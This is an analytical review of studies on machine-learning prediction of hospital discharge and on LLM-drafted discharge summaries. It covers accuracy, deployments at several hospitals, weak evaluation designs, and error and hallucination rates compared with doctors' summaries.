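*Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 2,000 notes about patients who had spine surgery at the University of California, Irvine. The best were older methods that weight words by how often they occur. One identified 71% of next-day discharges, and 36% of the patients it flagged did leave the next day. The highest AUROC was 0.80, while small language models retrained for the task scored between 0.55 and 0.59. One of these flagged nearly every patient, but it was trained on only a tenth of the data, in a single pass. Because all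 the retrained models are tiny by current standards, the study is weak evidence about what a strong language model could do, though it does show that hospitals shouldn't assume a newer method is better.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), the same team trained one of these models on notes from the day of the operation and measured how much each word contributed to its predictions. Words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" ranked near the top. Notes often contain phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the model had learned to repeat a decision that the surgeon had already written down.

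The researchers blanked out these words in the training notes and retrained the model. It became less overconfident and better calibrated, but it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day, and its AUROC did not consistently improve. Models that used only coded data, such as the type of operation, instead of notes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. Stays after planned spine surgery are easy to predict from coded data because the operation largely determines their length.

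Cho and colleagues treat phrases that reveal a planned discharge mainly as a flaw, while accepting that some reflect legitimate planning. Whether they are a flaw depends on who uses the prediction. The surgeon who wrote "home tomorrow" gains nothing from a model that repeats it. A bed manager responsible for 20 wards might gain a lot, because the plans are scattered across hundreds of patients' notes and nobody has time to read them all. But a high AUROC from such a model measures how well it collects doctors' plans and doesn't show that it can judge recovery.

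A larger general-purpose model, Llama 3.3-70B, had different problems. In *Large Language Models for the Prediction of Hospital Discharge* (June 2026), Bell, Guzman and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave it the notes on 1,000 medical and surgical inpatients from the previous day up to 6 a.m. and had it predict whether each would leave that day. They then examined 202 of its errors. In 178 of them, the model predicted that a patient would stay who in fact left, and in the other 24 it predicted that a patient would leave who in fact stayed.

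The published abstract gives no sensitivity or positive predictive value. If those 202 were all the errors, the model was right about 80% of the time. When a fifth of patients leave each day, predicting that nobody will leave is also right about 80% of the time.

The model was too cautious. It gave too much weight to how sick patients had been on arrival and how complicated their surgery was, and too little to their current condition. It also treated problems that an outpatient clinic could handle as reasons to stay. When it wrongly predicted a discharge, it had often failed to account for a specialty's usual routine or for the wishes of a patient who was well enough to leave but did not want to. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably reason better about a patient's current condition, but they would still need information about local routines, such as a particular surgical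 team keeping every patient for a second night.

### Do models predict better than clinicians?

Wards usually predict discharges by asking doctors and nurses, so a model should be compared with their predictions. *Real-time prediction of inpatient length of stay for discharge prioritization* (Barnes, Hamrock and colleagues, 2015) did this on one American medical unit, where clinicians met each morning to predict who would go home that day. Using data from more than 8,000 stays, the model correctly identified more of the patients who left than the clinicians did, but it also wrongly flagged more of those who stayed. The two scored about equally on Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, but the model predicted the total number of discharges each day more accurately.

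Predicting discharges early in the morning is hard for everyone. Wei and colleagues list a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 66% for one version of this model, which gives a Youden's index of only 0.26.

A much larger comparison, by Wei and colleagues in Oxford (2025), covers admissions up to October 2024. Clinicians recorded a prediction in fewer than 5% of admissions. For emergency patients, they predicted the right day 21% of the time and were too early 54% of the time. A few hundred of the predicted dates had already passed when they were entered. The hospitals had no formal guidance on making these predictions, and some of the early dates may have been deliberate, since a team can also treat an expected date as a target.

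A model also predicted, at the same moments, which of four bands each patient's remaining stay would fall into. For planned admissions it did about as well as the clinicians. For emergency admissions it chose the right band 44% of the time, against 40% for the clinicians, but two differences within this overall result were much larger.

| Emergency patient's actual remaining stay | Clinicians correct | Model correct |
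|---|---|---|
| 0–2 days | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| 3–6 days | 56.0% | 28.8% |
| 7–14 days | 13.6% | 35.8% |
| More than 14 days | 2.2% | 36.7% |

Clinicians did better than the model with patients who left within a week, but they rarely foresaw stays of more than two weeks. This is partly because anyone who predicts an early discharge for nearly everyone will be right about the patients who do leave early. The model's advantage lies entirely in the longer stays, which suggests that it would be most useful for warning staff that a patient is likely to be in hospital for weeks, so that they can start arranging care sooner. Experienced staff need the least help with predicting the next day's discharges, although a list of these is the most obvious product.

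Even that advantage is uncertain. The model again used diagnosis codes from the end of the stay, though the clinicians probably knew much of that information. Its accuracy for emergency patients also fell during the stay, from an AUROC of about 0.80 the day after admission to 0.65 after a week. The patients for whom clinicians recorded a date were older and sicker than average, so the comparison may not hold for other patients. The model's clearest practical advantage is that it makes a prediction for every patient every day, and the clinicians fell far short of this.

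### Leaving hospital and being fit to leave

Discharge models learn from when patients left rather than when they could have left, so they also learn past delays. Suppose a hospital discharges few patients on Sundays because fewer senior doctors are there to approve it. A model that uses the day of the week will correctly give a patient a low probability of leaving on Sunday, even if the patient is well enough to go. The Oxford model also uses past lengths of stay on the ward, so it will tend to predict later discharges for patients on wards that have always been slow to discharge.

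Researchers sometimes conflate being ready to leave hospital with leaving. Bishop and colleagues describe their Oxford model as ranking patients by "readiness for discharge", but they trained and tested it on actual departures. They propose that a clinician screen the 20% of patients with the highest scores, a sensible safeguard that the study did not test.

Their accuracy figures also need careful reading, because the researchers balanced the data so that half of all patients left within 24 hours. Among emergency patients still in hospital after seven days, 71% of those ranked in the top fifth for likelihood of discharge left in that time. If only 18% of patients had left, as in the later Oxford data, the model's positive predictive value would be roughly 35%.

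Safavi, Khaniyev and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Aid Discharge Processes*, went further than most by investigating why predictions failed. Their model for surgical patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston had an AUROC of 0.84, a sensitivity of 57% and a positive predictive value of 52%, close to the Oxford results. They ran it live for 104 days in 2018 on two surgical floors with 63 beds. Whenever a patient stayed longer than predicted, the ward team discussed the reason at its next meeting, and a researcher checked the team's explanation against the patient's notes.

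Of the 605 patients, 136 stayed in hospital when the model had predicted they would leave. In 41 cases (30%) there was a clinical barrier, so the model had been wrong about the patient's condition. Another 30 (22%) stayed because of differences in how doctors practise. The remaining 65 (48%) had no clinical reason to be there. Staff had been slow to follow up on the progress of 22 of them, 11 were waiting for arrangements at home or in another facility, 7 had stayed because they or their families asked to, and nobody could find a reason for the other 25. The researchers estimated that 128 bed days were avoidable, or 1.2 beds on an average day.

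A wrong prediction can therefore still be useful. The usual measures count all 136 as errors, but up to 95 of these patients may have been able to go home. If the Boston proportions applied to the 68 emergency patients whom the Oxford model wrongly flags each day, about 20 would have a clear medical reason to stay in hospital and about 33 would have none. The proportions may well not apply, since emergency patients are often older and frailer than people recovering from surgery. The Boston team also looked only at patients who stayed longer than the model predicted, and did not check whether any who left on the predicted day had gone too soon.

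*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compares a model's assessments of who could leave intensive care with doctors' decisions on 1,986 patient-days in 2020. The two agreed 84.5% of the time, but mostly on patients who were obviously staying. The model classified only 89 of the 209 patients whom doctors moved out as ready to leave.

The other 120 had about twice the risk of an adverse outcome within 72 hours (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9 times). This is some evidence that the model detected real danger signs. It doesn't show that keeping those patients longer would have helped, because they may simply have been sicker, and doctors may have known that and had good reasons to move them. Patients leaving intensive care usually go to a ward rather than home, so the result also can't be applied directly to hospital discharge.

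Another approach is to change what the model learns from. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* judges a model against experts' recommendations about where older patients should go after surgery. The hospital's actual choices matched the experts' recommendations 73% of the time, and the model's matched them 82% of the time. Scoring the model against the hospital's past choices would have counted every improvement on them as an error.

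English hospitals could try something similar for timing by training models to predict the discharge ready date. The target would then exclude delays in finding a carer or a care-home place, but it would still include any delays before that date.

Researchers can also predict which patients' discharge will be delayed. *Developing a decision support tool to predict delayed discharge from hospitals* (Pahlevani, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) used Nova Scotia records from 2015 to 2022 to identify at admission the patients who were likely to stay in an acute bed they no longer needed. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) aimed to predict which patients in Southampton would need further care after hospital. Forecasts like these would give the ward a reason to contact the care transfer hub in the first days of a stay, when an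 ordinary discharge model would predict only that the patient won't leave the next day.

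## Whether discharge predictions shorten hospital stays

Researchers have evaluated four deployments in which staff used discharge predictions, and reported shorter stays or fewer surplus days for at least some patients in each. None of the four teams randomised which wards or patients got the tool. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a general discharge prediction model. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement the predictions caused.

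### Two units improved and two did not

Levin, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning-based hospital discharge predictions*, tested a separate model on each of four hospital units in a study led from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Some of these researchers had earlier built the model that was compared with clinicians at a morning meeting. This time the clinicians could see the predictions, which appeared on the electronic board where staff already tracked their patients. The predictions were meant to support rounds at which staff from several professions discuss which patients are close to leaving and what is delaying them.

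The predictions were only moderately accurate. Across 12,470 patients, the AUROC for same-day and next-day discharge ranged from 0.70 to 0.80, below the 0.86 that the Oxford model reached for emergency patients. At worst, a model predicted discharge for 52% of the patients who stayed. Stays still fell by more than 12 hours on one medical unit and on a telemetry unit, where staff monitor patients' heart rhythms continuously. They did not change detectably on a surgical unit or a second medical unit.

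Levin and colleagues used an interrupted time series, so an existing downward trend should not explain the result. A change that affected all four units, such as a mild winter, probably does not explain it either, because two of the units did not improve. But a new manager or an extra pharmacist on one of the successful units could still have shortened stays there.

The two medical units used the same kind of software but got different results. Levin and colleagues report that execution varied between units, which suggests that what staff did with the predictions mattered more than the predictions. For instance, a nurse on one unit might review the flagged patients every morning and chase their missing blood tests, while staff on another might never discuss the flags. The surgical unit may have had less to gain, if the type of operation already determined how long most patients stayed. The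 differences could also be due to chance, because with only four units, a modest benefit on all of them could look like a large benefit on two and none on the others.

### Hartford's stays rose, but by less than on other units

The largest deployment is at Hartford HealthCare, which has seven hospitals in Connecticut. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2025) describes models that estimate each patient's chance of leaving within 24 or 48 hours, of moving to or from intensive care, and of dying in hospital. Another model predicts where the patient will go next. Software updates the predictions every morning and displays them with colour-coded alerts. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers (staff who arrange patients' care after hospital) use them when they review patients each day.

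The team had to decide how high a patient's predicted probability of discharge should be before an alert appears. An earlier version of the study, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), describes a threshold change that raised sensitivity from 0.598 to 0.746 and lowered positive predictive value from 0.698 to 0.621. For every 100 patients who left, the old threshold correctly flagged about 60 and wrongly flagged 26 others, while the new threshold correctly flagged about 75 and wrongly flagged 46. Only about 43% of the additional alerts were therefore correct.

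That trade-off could still be worthwhile. If an alert prompts a one-minute conversation about whether a patient needs transport, 20 more false alarms add only about 20 minutes of conversation, and staff can prepare for the discharge of 15 more patients. False alarms waste more work if they prompt the pharmacy to make up medicines. If staff see too many wrong alerts, they may also start to ignore the right ones.

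The 2023 version reports that the tool cut the average stay by 0.67 days, or about 16 hours. But stays on the units that used it did not get shorter.

| Units | Average stay before | Average stay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with the tool | 4.76 days | 4.98 days | +0.22 |
| 12 without it | 4.96 days | 5.85 days | +0.89 |

The 0.67 days is the difference between the two increases. This method, called difference-in-differences, is better than a before-and-after comparison, which would have made the tool look slightly harmful. It assumes that without the tool, stays on the 15 units would have risen by 0.89 days, as they did on the other 12.

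That is a strong assumption, because an 18% rise in the average stay is large. If the 12 units began taking sicker patients or lost some of their therapists, the tool would look more effective than it was. One average before and one after cannot show whether the two groups had been following similar trends. The 0.67 is also exactly what the four raw averages give, so it isn't adjusted for differences in patients' age or illness. Although the study covered many thousands of patients, they were treated in only 27 units. Patients on the same unit share doctors and routines, so a few unusual units could shift the result considerably.

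The 2025 version, which was peer reviewed, reports an average reduction of 0.63 days, or about 15 hours, and projected financial benefits of $52 million to $67 million a year. It also gives a plausible explanation, that doctors who use the tool start the administrative work of discharge earlier. Earlier paperwork could well save several hours, but an average saving of 15 hours is harder to explain unless many patients had been missing a cut-off and staying another night.

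More recent figures from Hartford are smaller. In *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026), Daniel Kombert, a Hartford executive and co-author of the study, reports that stays are about 5% shorter than before the tool was introduced, or six hours on a five-day stay. Kombert credits the tool together with standardised rounds, a discharge date set by each patient's doctor, and a policy of keeping doctors mainly on one unit. If the tool accounts for half the reduction, it saves three hours on such a stay. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 5% is a before-and-after figure and the 0.63 days is relative to units where stays were getting longer. Still, a hospital considering the software would be wise to plan for a saving nearer the lower figure.

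Hartford HealthCare and Dimitris Bertsimas, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the study, set up a company called H2O in 2022 to sell the software. Bertsimas is its board chairman and managing member, according to the Hartford Business Journal. Health News Hub's *New Data Analytics Can Predict Patient Outcomes and Improve Care* reported that H2O intended to market its products to healthcare organisations worldwide. H2O's website also lists a partner, the consulting firm Dynamic Ideas, which Bertsimas co-founded and which employed another co-author of the study. These interests don't make the result wrong, but people who stand to gain from a large effect chose how to measure it, and no independent team seems to have repeated the analysis.

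### Comparing one year with another

Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used a prediction model throughout 2023. It had normally estimated a three-day stay for every patient. Eighteen hours after admission, the model puts each patient into one of five groups, from a one-day stay to five days or more. The predicted discharge date appears in its own column on the list staff review at rounds, next to the date clinicians have chosen. The model runs only once per patient, so its prediction doesn't change even if the patient gets worse.

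Virtua's developers trained the model on a national benchmark, the typical length of stay for patients in the same diagnosis group, so its predicted discharge date is closer to a target than to a forecast. On average, the model's dates were 0.12 days earlier than the benchmark and clinicians' first estimates were 1.22 days earlier, while patients actually stayed 0.56 days longer than the benchmark. (These averages count any stay of more than five days as five.) The model's dates were therefore about a day later than the clinicians' estimates. If the model shortened stays, it probably did so by giving social workers a believable date to work towards. In the United States, social workers often need an insurer's approval before a patient can move to a rehabilitation centre, and they can apply earlier if they know roughly when the patient will leave.

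Days in excess of the benchmark fell by 13,883, or 19%, between 2022 and 2023, from about 73,000 to 59,000. This is weak evidence that the model shortened stays, because there was no control group, Virtua introduced other technology at the same time, and the Omicron wave of COVID-19 at the start of 2022 probably made that year's excess unusually high. The model also performed worse in use than in testing. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.53 on past patients and 0.44 on new ones, probably in part because the live data differed from the archived records used in training.

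Two doctors in South Australia created the Adelaide Score, which uses vital signs and laboratory tests to estimate how likely a patient is to leave hospital. *The Adelaide Score* (Kovoor, Stretton and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it at Lyell McEwin Hospital during the first 28 days of April 2024. From Thursday to Sunday, a senior nurse and a pharmacist received a list of patients with a high chance of discharge and worked to get them home. The median stay was 2.9 days, down from 3.1 days in the same 28 days of 2023.

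The difference is statistically significant, but the median stay of patients who left at weekends did not change significantly, even though the nurse and pharmacist worked mostly around the weekend. Their work on Thursdays and Fridays may have got people home before Saturday, or stays may have been shorter in April 2024 than in April 2023 for reasons unrelated to the score. Kovoor and colleagues also convert the 0.2-day difference into savings of about A$9.6 million a year by multiplying a four-week estimate by 13. This is optimistic, because a fall in the median does not guarantee an equal fall in total bed days, and a hospital that refills the bed does not spend less.

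*The Adelaide Score*, a conference abstract by Bacchi and Leslie, describes a second test that came later, when four hospitals unexpectedly lost the score and several related digital tools. Across 2,097 admissions, the median stay rose from 1.7 to 2.0 days. Seeing stays shorten when a tool is introduced and lengthen when it is lost is better evidence than seeing either change alone. But because staff lost several tools at once, the score's contribution is unknown, and suddenly losing any familiar system might slow a ward down for a while.

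Joshua Kovoor and Stephen Bacchi created the score and helped evaluate it. They have extended it to a second hospital and are discussing it with three more, according to AusDoc's *Hospitals roll out software that tracks vital signs and ward notes*.

### Why alerts often change little

Randomised trials of other medical AI help to explain why an accurate prediction can leave patients' care unchanged. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 such trials, and none of the trials it describes tested discharge prediction. Forty had favourable results, but results were more mixed among the 15 trials of tools that predict outcomes or support decisions. In those trials, success seemed to depend largely on how the output reached staff.

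In one American trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions, an AI system found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records. Clinicians accepted 22.1% of its alerts, and the quality of care did not significantly improve. In Denmark, software that analysed emergency calls recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, but call handlers often disregarded its alerts and did not recognise significantly more arrests than without it. Another American trial gave clinicians machine-learning predictions about 5,071 surgical patients, and the clinicians became no better at predicting deaths or kidney injury.

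Each of these tools required busy staff to stop, decide whether to believe the prediction, and work out what to do next. More successful tools came with a specific action. In a trial among 20,506 American patients, a model prompted doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. In a small Dutch trial, warning anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure was about to fall during surgery greatly reduced low blood pressure, presumably because they were already there and had the drugs ready.

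Doctors often already know that a patient will leave tomorrow, and a discharge alert doesn't show whether the patient still needs a prescription, a scan or a ride home. A doctor with 15 patients might get five alerts one morning, three for patients whose discharge the doctor has already arranged and two that are wrong. If this happens every day, the doctor will probably be closing the alerts unread by the end of the week.

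Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that tools work better as part of the normal workflow than as interruptions or extra risk scores. This fits the evidence, but they noticed the pattern across very different trials, and no trial in the review set out to test it. The two categories also overlap, since a prompt to talk to a dying patient is also an interruption. The reviewers rated only 16 of the 54 trials as having a low risk of bias, and the results they report for the 15 prediction and decision-support trials add up to 16 trials.

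In a newer emergency department trial, a model predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition did, with an AUROC of 0.84. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), seeing the score changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients, and length of stay was similar with and without the score.

The closest study to a randomised trial of discharge prediction, published in 2022, involved COVID-19 patients at four American hospitals. For about half the patients, staff could see a green, orange or red score meant to identify those at low risk who might be ready to go home. The researchers did not detect that patients with visible scores left any sooner than patients whose scores were hidden. The study covered one disease in an unusual year, so it does not settle the question for ordinary wards, but it suggests that showing staff a score is not enough to shorten stays.

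The deployments all have a routine for using the prediction. Hartford's teams discuss it at an existing meeting. Siwicki reports that doctors there first had to open a separate program to see it, and that use improved after the hospital group moved it into the main patient record at their request. The Adelaide Score goes to a nurse and a pharmacist whose job is to act on it, and its creators deliberately do not show it to the doctors treating the patient.

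Case managers may make better use of discharge predictions than doctors. In *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool*, Dunn, Schmer and Truong studied the users of a tool that predicts discharge within 48 hours. Case managers used it widely, but clinicians engaged little with it and had only moderate confidence in it. Many users had not heard much about the tool, doubted its accuracy or could not see how it worked. Case managers have more reason to check the predictions, because booking a rehabilitation bed takes days and the doctor's plan may not be in the notes yet.

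### Whether patients left too soon

A shorter stay is an improvement only if the patient was ready to leave. Average length of stay can fall even when a patient is discharged too early. Suppose a woman with pneumonia goes home after four days, relapses and returns for five more. The hospital records two stays averaging 4.5 days. If she had recovered during a single six-day stay, the average would have been higher, but she would have spent three fewer days in hospital. Evaluations of these tools therefore need to count readmissions, deaths after discharge and returns to the emergency department.

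There is little evidence on any of the three. The abstract by Levin and colleagues and Virtua's published results give no figures for them. At Hartford, Na and colleagues report that combining the model's 48-hour predictions with doctors' own would allow between 10% and 28.7% more discharges, with fewer readmissions within 7 and 30 days. But they calculated this from stays before the deployment, so it is an estimate of what could happen if staff followed both predictions. It does not show whether more patients came back once staff had the tool, which matters because there were up to 46 wrong alerts for every 75 right ones.

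Kovoor and colleagues measured readmissions after deployment. The share of patients who returned within seven days fell from 7.1% to 5.0%, which is reassuring, since discharging people too early should have raised it. But the fall is also a little suspicious, because getting patients home a few hours sooner would not normally prevent three in ten readmissions. The pharmacist may have helped by sorting out people's medicines before they left, or the patients in April 2024 may have been healthier than those in April 2023, in which case their stays would have been shorter anyway.

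Deaths in hospital did not change significantly in the Adelaide study, but this is the wrong measure for detecting premature discharge, because a patient sent home too soon may die at home or in another hospital.

Another problem is that the score's developers left out patients who were readmitted within 30 days, as Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*. The training data therefore included few failed discharges, the cases where readiness is hardest to judge. The model flags few patients, which may offset some of this risk. In the developers' tests, the version that predicted discharges 12 hours ahead flagged only 29% of the patients who left, but also only 2% of those who stayed.

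A better measure would be the total days each patient spends in hospital in the 30 days after admission, including any readmission, reported alongside deaths and emergency visits. A hospital group could introduce the predictions ward by ward in random order and collect most of these figures from its existing records. Hartford introduced its tool gradually, so it could have done this at little extra cost.

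## How often AI-written discharge summaries are wrong

Unedited AI drafts of discharge summaries often contain errors, and so do the summaries doctors write. Studies disagree about which are worse. In a San Francisco study, AI drafts had 60% more errors than doctors' summaries, mainly because they left more out. In a London study, doctors judged AI drafts fit to sign much more often than their colleagues' summaries, and thought them less likely to cause harm. The two studies used different models, prompts and doctors, and also counted errors differently.

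These studies tested drafts before any clinician had corrected them, so the results apply to the summaries a reviewing doctor receives rather than the ones sent to the GP.

### How hospital notes become a draft

A team at Imperial College London describes the process in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026), a small development study. The software collected the clinical documents from a patient's stay and removed formatting and stock phrases. It left out some nursing notes and records of ward meetings, which junior doctors had considered less useful for writing summaries, and put the rest in the order staff wrote them. The team used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could take in 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. If a patient's notes were longer, the software cut them into five overlapping pieces and GPT-4 removed repeated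 information from each.

The notes then go to the model with a prompt containing instructions, a template and four good examples. The model writes a clinical summary and a plan with requests for the GP. It generates the text one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the prompt, the notes and the text so far.

A summary can omit information because the model never received it. If only a nurse recorded that the woman with pneumonia can't manage her stairs, and the software leaves out that note, the model can't mention it. Software that removes repetition can also delete a real result, because two blood results from consecutive days can look like the same result copied twice. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study, tested a tool from the records company Epic that receives laboratory and scan results only if someone has typed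 them into a note. Omissions can also occur when the model has the full record, because it has to select what to include.

Inaccuracies often come from notes that were true when written but are now out of date. A doctor may plan a test on Monday and cancel it on Wednesday, and both notes stay in the record. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* that GPT-4 had twice reported an interim plan as the final one. In one case, it listed tests and psychiatric recommendations to follow up, as planned at the shift handover, although doctors had since decided that the patient was safe to go home.

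Hallucinations tend to appear where the notes lack information that a discharge summary usually includes. Most summaries name a follow-up appointment, so a sentence naming one is a likely continuation of the text even if nobody has booked it. Williams and colleagues told the model not to add anything missing from the note, but it still invented appointments with specialists 11 times in 100 summaries.

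Some errors come from the record itself. If a doctor entered the wrong dose, a draft that repeats it counts as correct in these studies, though the error could still harm the patient. Occasionally the software produces no draft. Imperial's software at first rejected some notes because a content filter classified their language as violent, and the team then changed the filter. Of 300 cases, the Dutch team excluded six in which the tool had failed to produce a summary.

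### San Francisco: similar quality, more errors

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by doctors and by AI for 100 randomly chosen stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote a narrative of each stay from the notes. Twenty-two senior doctors reviewed these narratives alongside those written by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. Fourteen of the reviewers worked on hospital wards, and the other eight were family doctors and nursing-facility doctors, who normally receive these summaries.

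Two ward doctors independently checked each pair of summaries against all the notes from the stay. This was fair because using the doctor-written summary as the answer key would have counted every difference as the model's mistake.

| Average errors per summary | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

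Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. The reviewers still rated overall quality about the same (3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for the doctors) and had no clear preference. They found the AI narratives more concise but less comprehensive, and a reader who likes a short summary may not notice what it leaves out.

The difference between the hallucination figures is small enough to be chance. A doctor may also include details in the summary that were never recorded in the notes, such as a remembered conversation with the patient's daughter. The reviewers would have to count these as hallucinations even if they were accurate.

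They also scored each error for potential harm, where 0 is none, 1 is distress or inconvenience, 3 is temporary harm, 4 is permanent harm and 7 is possible death. The average error scored 1.35 in the AI narratives and 1.34 in the doctors'. Whole narratives scored 0.84 for the AI and 0.36 for the doctors, which is consistent with the AI making more errors of similar severity.

Both averages are low, but a low average can still include a few dangerous errors. Six errors in the AI narratives scored 4 or higher, compared with five in the doctors'. All of these serious errors were omissions, except for one of the AI's. The model therefore made many more errors in total but about the same number of serious ones, although 11 serious errors are too few for a firm comparison.

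The study covered relatively easy cases. Only 6,189 of the university's 145,501 hospital medicine stays, or 4%, met its criteria. The researchers excluded stays shorter than three days or longer than six, patients who had moved between specialties, and records too long for the model they first planned to use. Stays of several weeks under several teams are harder to summarise, and GPs probably need those summaries more.

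### Groningen: equal scores, less trust

The Dutch study tested Epic's tool at the University Medical Centre in Groningen on patients discharged during one week in April 2025. The tool used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, again without knowing the source of each summary. Two of them scored each pair, giving up to five points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness.

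The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors' and the AI's summaries. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries in routine care, but only 85.3% of the AI's. They disagreed about 34 AI summaries and both rejected nine.

The AI and the doctors had equal total scores because the AI scored lower for completeness but higher for conciseness. Being concise does not make up for the omission if the missing sentence asks the GP to repeat a kidney test. Whether reviewers would trust a summary is a cruder measure but probably a better indicator of safety. The share of summaries that at least one reviewer would not trust was about three times as high for the AI as for the doctors.

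The sample may also make the doctors' summaries look better than they are. Of the 1,065 patients who left that week, only 300 had a finished letter that the researchers could use. The study leaves out patients whose letters were unwritten, and having no letter a week after discharge is worse than having any of the letters it assessed.

### London: AI drafts did better than doctors

The largest comparison, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London, covered 1,294 hospital stays. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than those used in San Francisco and Groningen, to write summaries for about half of the stays. The rest had the summary a clinician had written at the time. According to Imperial, 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which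 ones AI had written. They would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with minor or no edits, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The AI summaries also scored higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

Yesil reports scores for potential harm from missing or incorrect information. In the clinical summary, 26.2% of AI versions scored 3 or higher, compared with 45.1% of clinicians' versions. In the plan and requested actions, which a GP has to act on, 26.8% of AI versions and 51.5% of clinicians' versions scored 3 or higher.

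These results are much better for AI than those from San Francisco or Groningen, and the study is several times larger. Its design is slightly weaker in one way, because each stay contributed only one summary, so the doctors compared different patients rather than two accounts of the same patient. With about 650 stays in each group, this should matter little, provided the researchers did not give the easier stays to the model. The patients were also fairly young, with a median age of 46, and half of them stayed three days or less.

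The doctors would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with minor or no edits, yet 26% of the summaries had high harm scores. Even if all of the 8% they would have refused had high harm scores, at least 18% of the summaries were both potentially harmful and fit to sign with minor or no edits. This is probably because a dangerous mistake can be quick to fix. Changing "stop" to "continue" next to the name of a heart drug is a minor edit, but failing to make it could put the patient back in hospital. The approval rate therefore reflects how much editing the drafts need more than how dangerous they would be unedited.

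The clinicians' harm scores also differ surprisingly between the two studies. In San Francisco the average doctor's narrative scored well below 1 on a scale of 0 to 7, while in London nearly half of clinicians' summaries scored 3 or more. London's doctors may well write worse summaries, but the reviewers probably also had different ideas of what counts as potential harm. It is therefore reasonable to compare AI with doctors within each study, but not to compare harm scores between the studies.

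Imperial's web page confuses the London comparison with Imperial's earlier development study and gives the wrong journal. The comparison appeared in *JAMA Network Open*, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz erstellt teilweise bessere Entlassungsberichte* (2026) confirms. The development study, published in *JMIR AI*, used GPT-4 on 52 hospital stays that doctors on the design team had picked from among their own patients. Nine of these stays were kept for the final test. The doctors would have signed eight of the nine drafts, five of them only after minor changes. With so few cases, the true share of drafts that doctors would refuse to sign could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The study also had no doctor-written summaries for comparison, so it shows little more than that the software can work.

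### Longer stays at Stony Brook

*Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that researchers at Stony Brook University in New York gave GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the records of 60 longer stays, which the San Francisco study had excluded. Doctors preferred the AI's summaries to the human-written ones 95% of the time, finding them easier to understand, explain to patients and use for follow-up care. They also judged that the AI had left out fewer clinically relevant facts.

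That reverses the San Francisco result on omissions. Two plausible reasons are that the model was newer and that long stays are harder for doctors to summarize. Rachel Wong, one of the researchers, told Newsday that reading weeks or months of reports could take hours. A tired doctor writing up a two-month stay may skip most of the notes, while the model processes all the notes that fit into its input. As records get longer, AI summaries may therefore get worse, but by less than doctors' summaries do.

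The reviewers found no significant difference in how much harm the two versions could do or how likely that harm was. Sixty cases is a small sample for detecting a difference in rare serious errors, but the result is still useful for interpreting the 95% figure, because a summary can be much nicer to read without being any safer.

The newer evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial with simulated patients, unedited AI drafts scored lower in most areas than notes doctors wrote alone or AI drafts that doctors edited. The unedited drafts scored about the same as the notes doctors wrote alone on potential for harm and fitness for clinical use. In South Korea, emergency doctors produced 300 notes by hand and 300 AI drafts from the same 50 cases. The AI drafts scored higher for completeness (4.34 out of 5, against 4.03), according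 to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

### Why the error rates differ so much

Some studies report the share of sentences with an error and others the share of summaries, and the two figures can be very different for much the same text. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at the London company Tortus AI, found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in AI-written clinical notes. A patient's GP reads the whole note, so the chance of reading a hallucination is higher than 1.47%.

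If each sentence in a text has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, regardless of the others, a 30-sentence text has about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^30). The chance is 14% for a 10-sentence text and 59% for a 60-sentence text.

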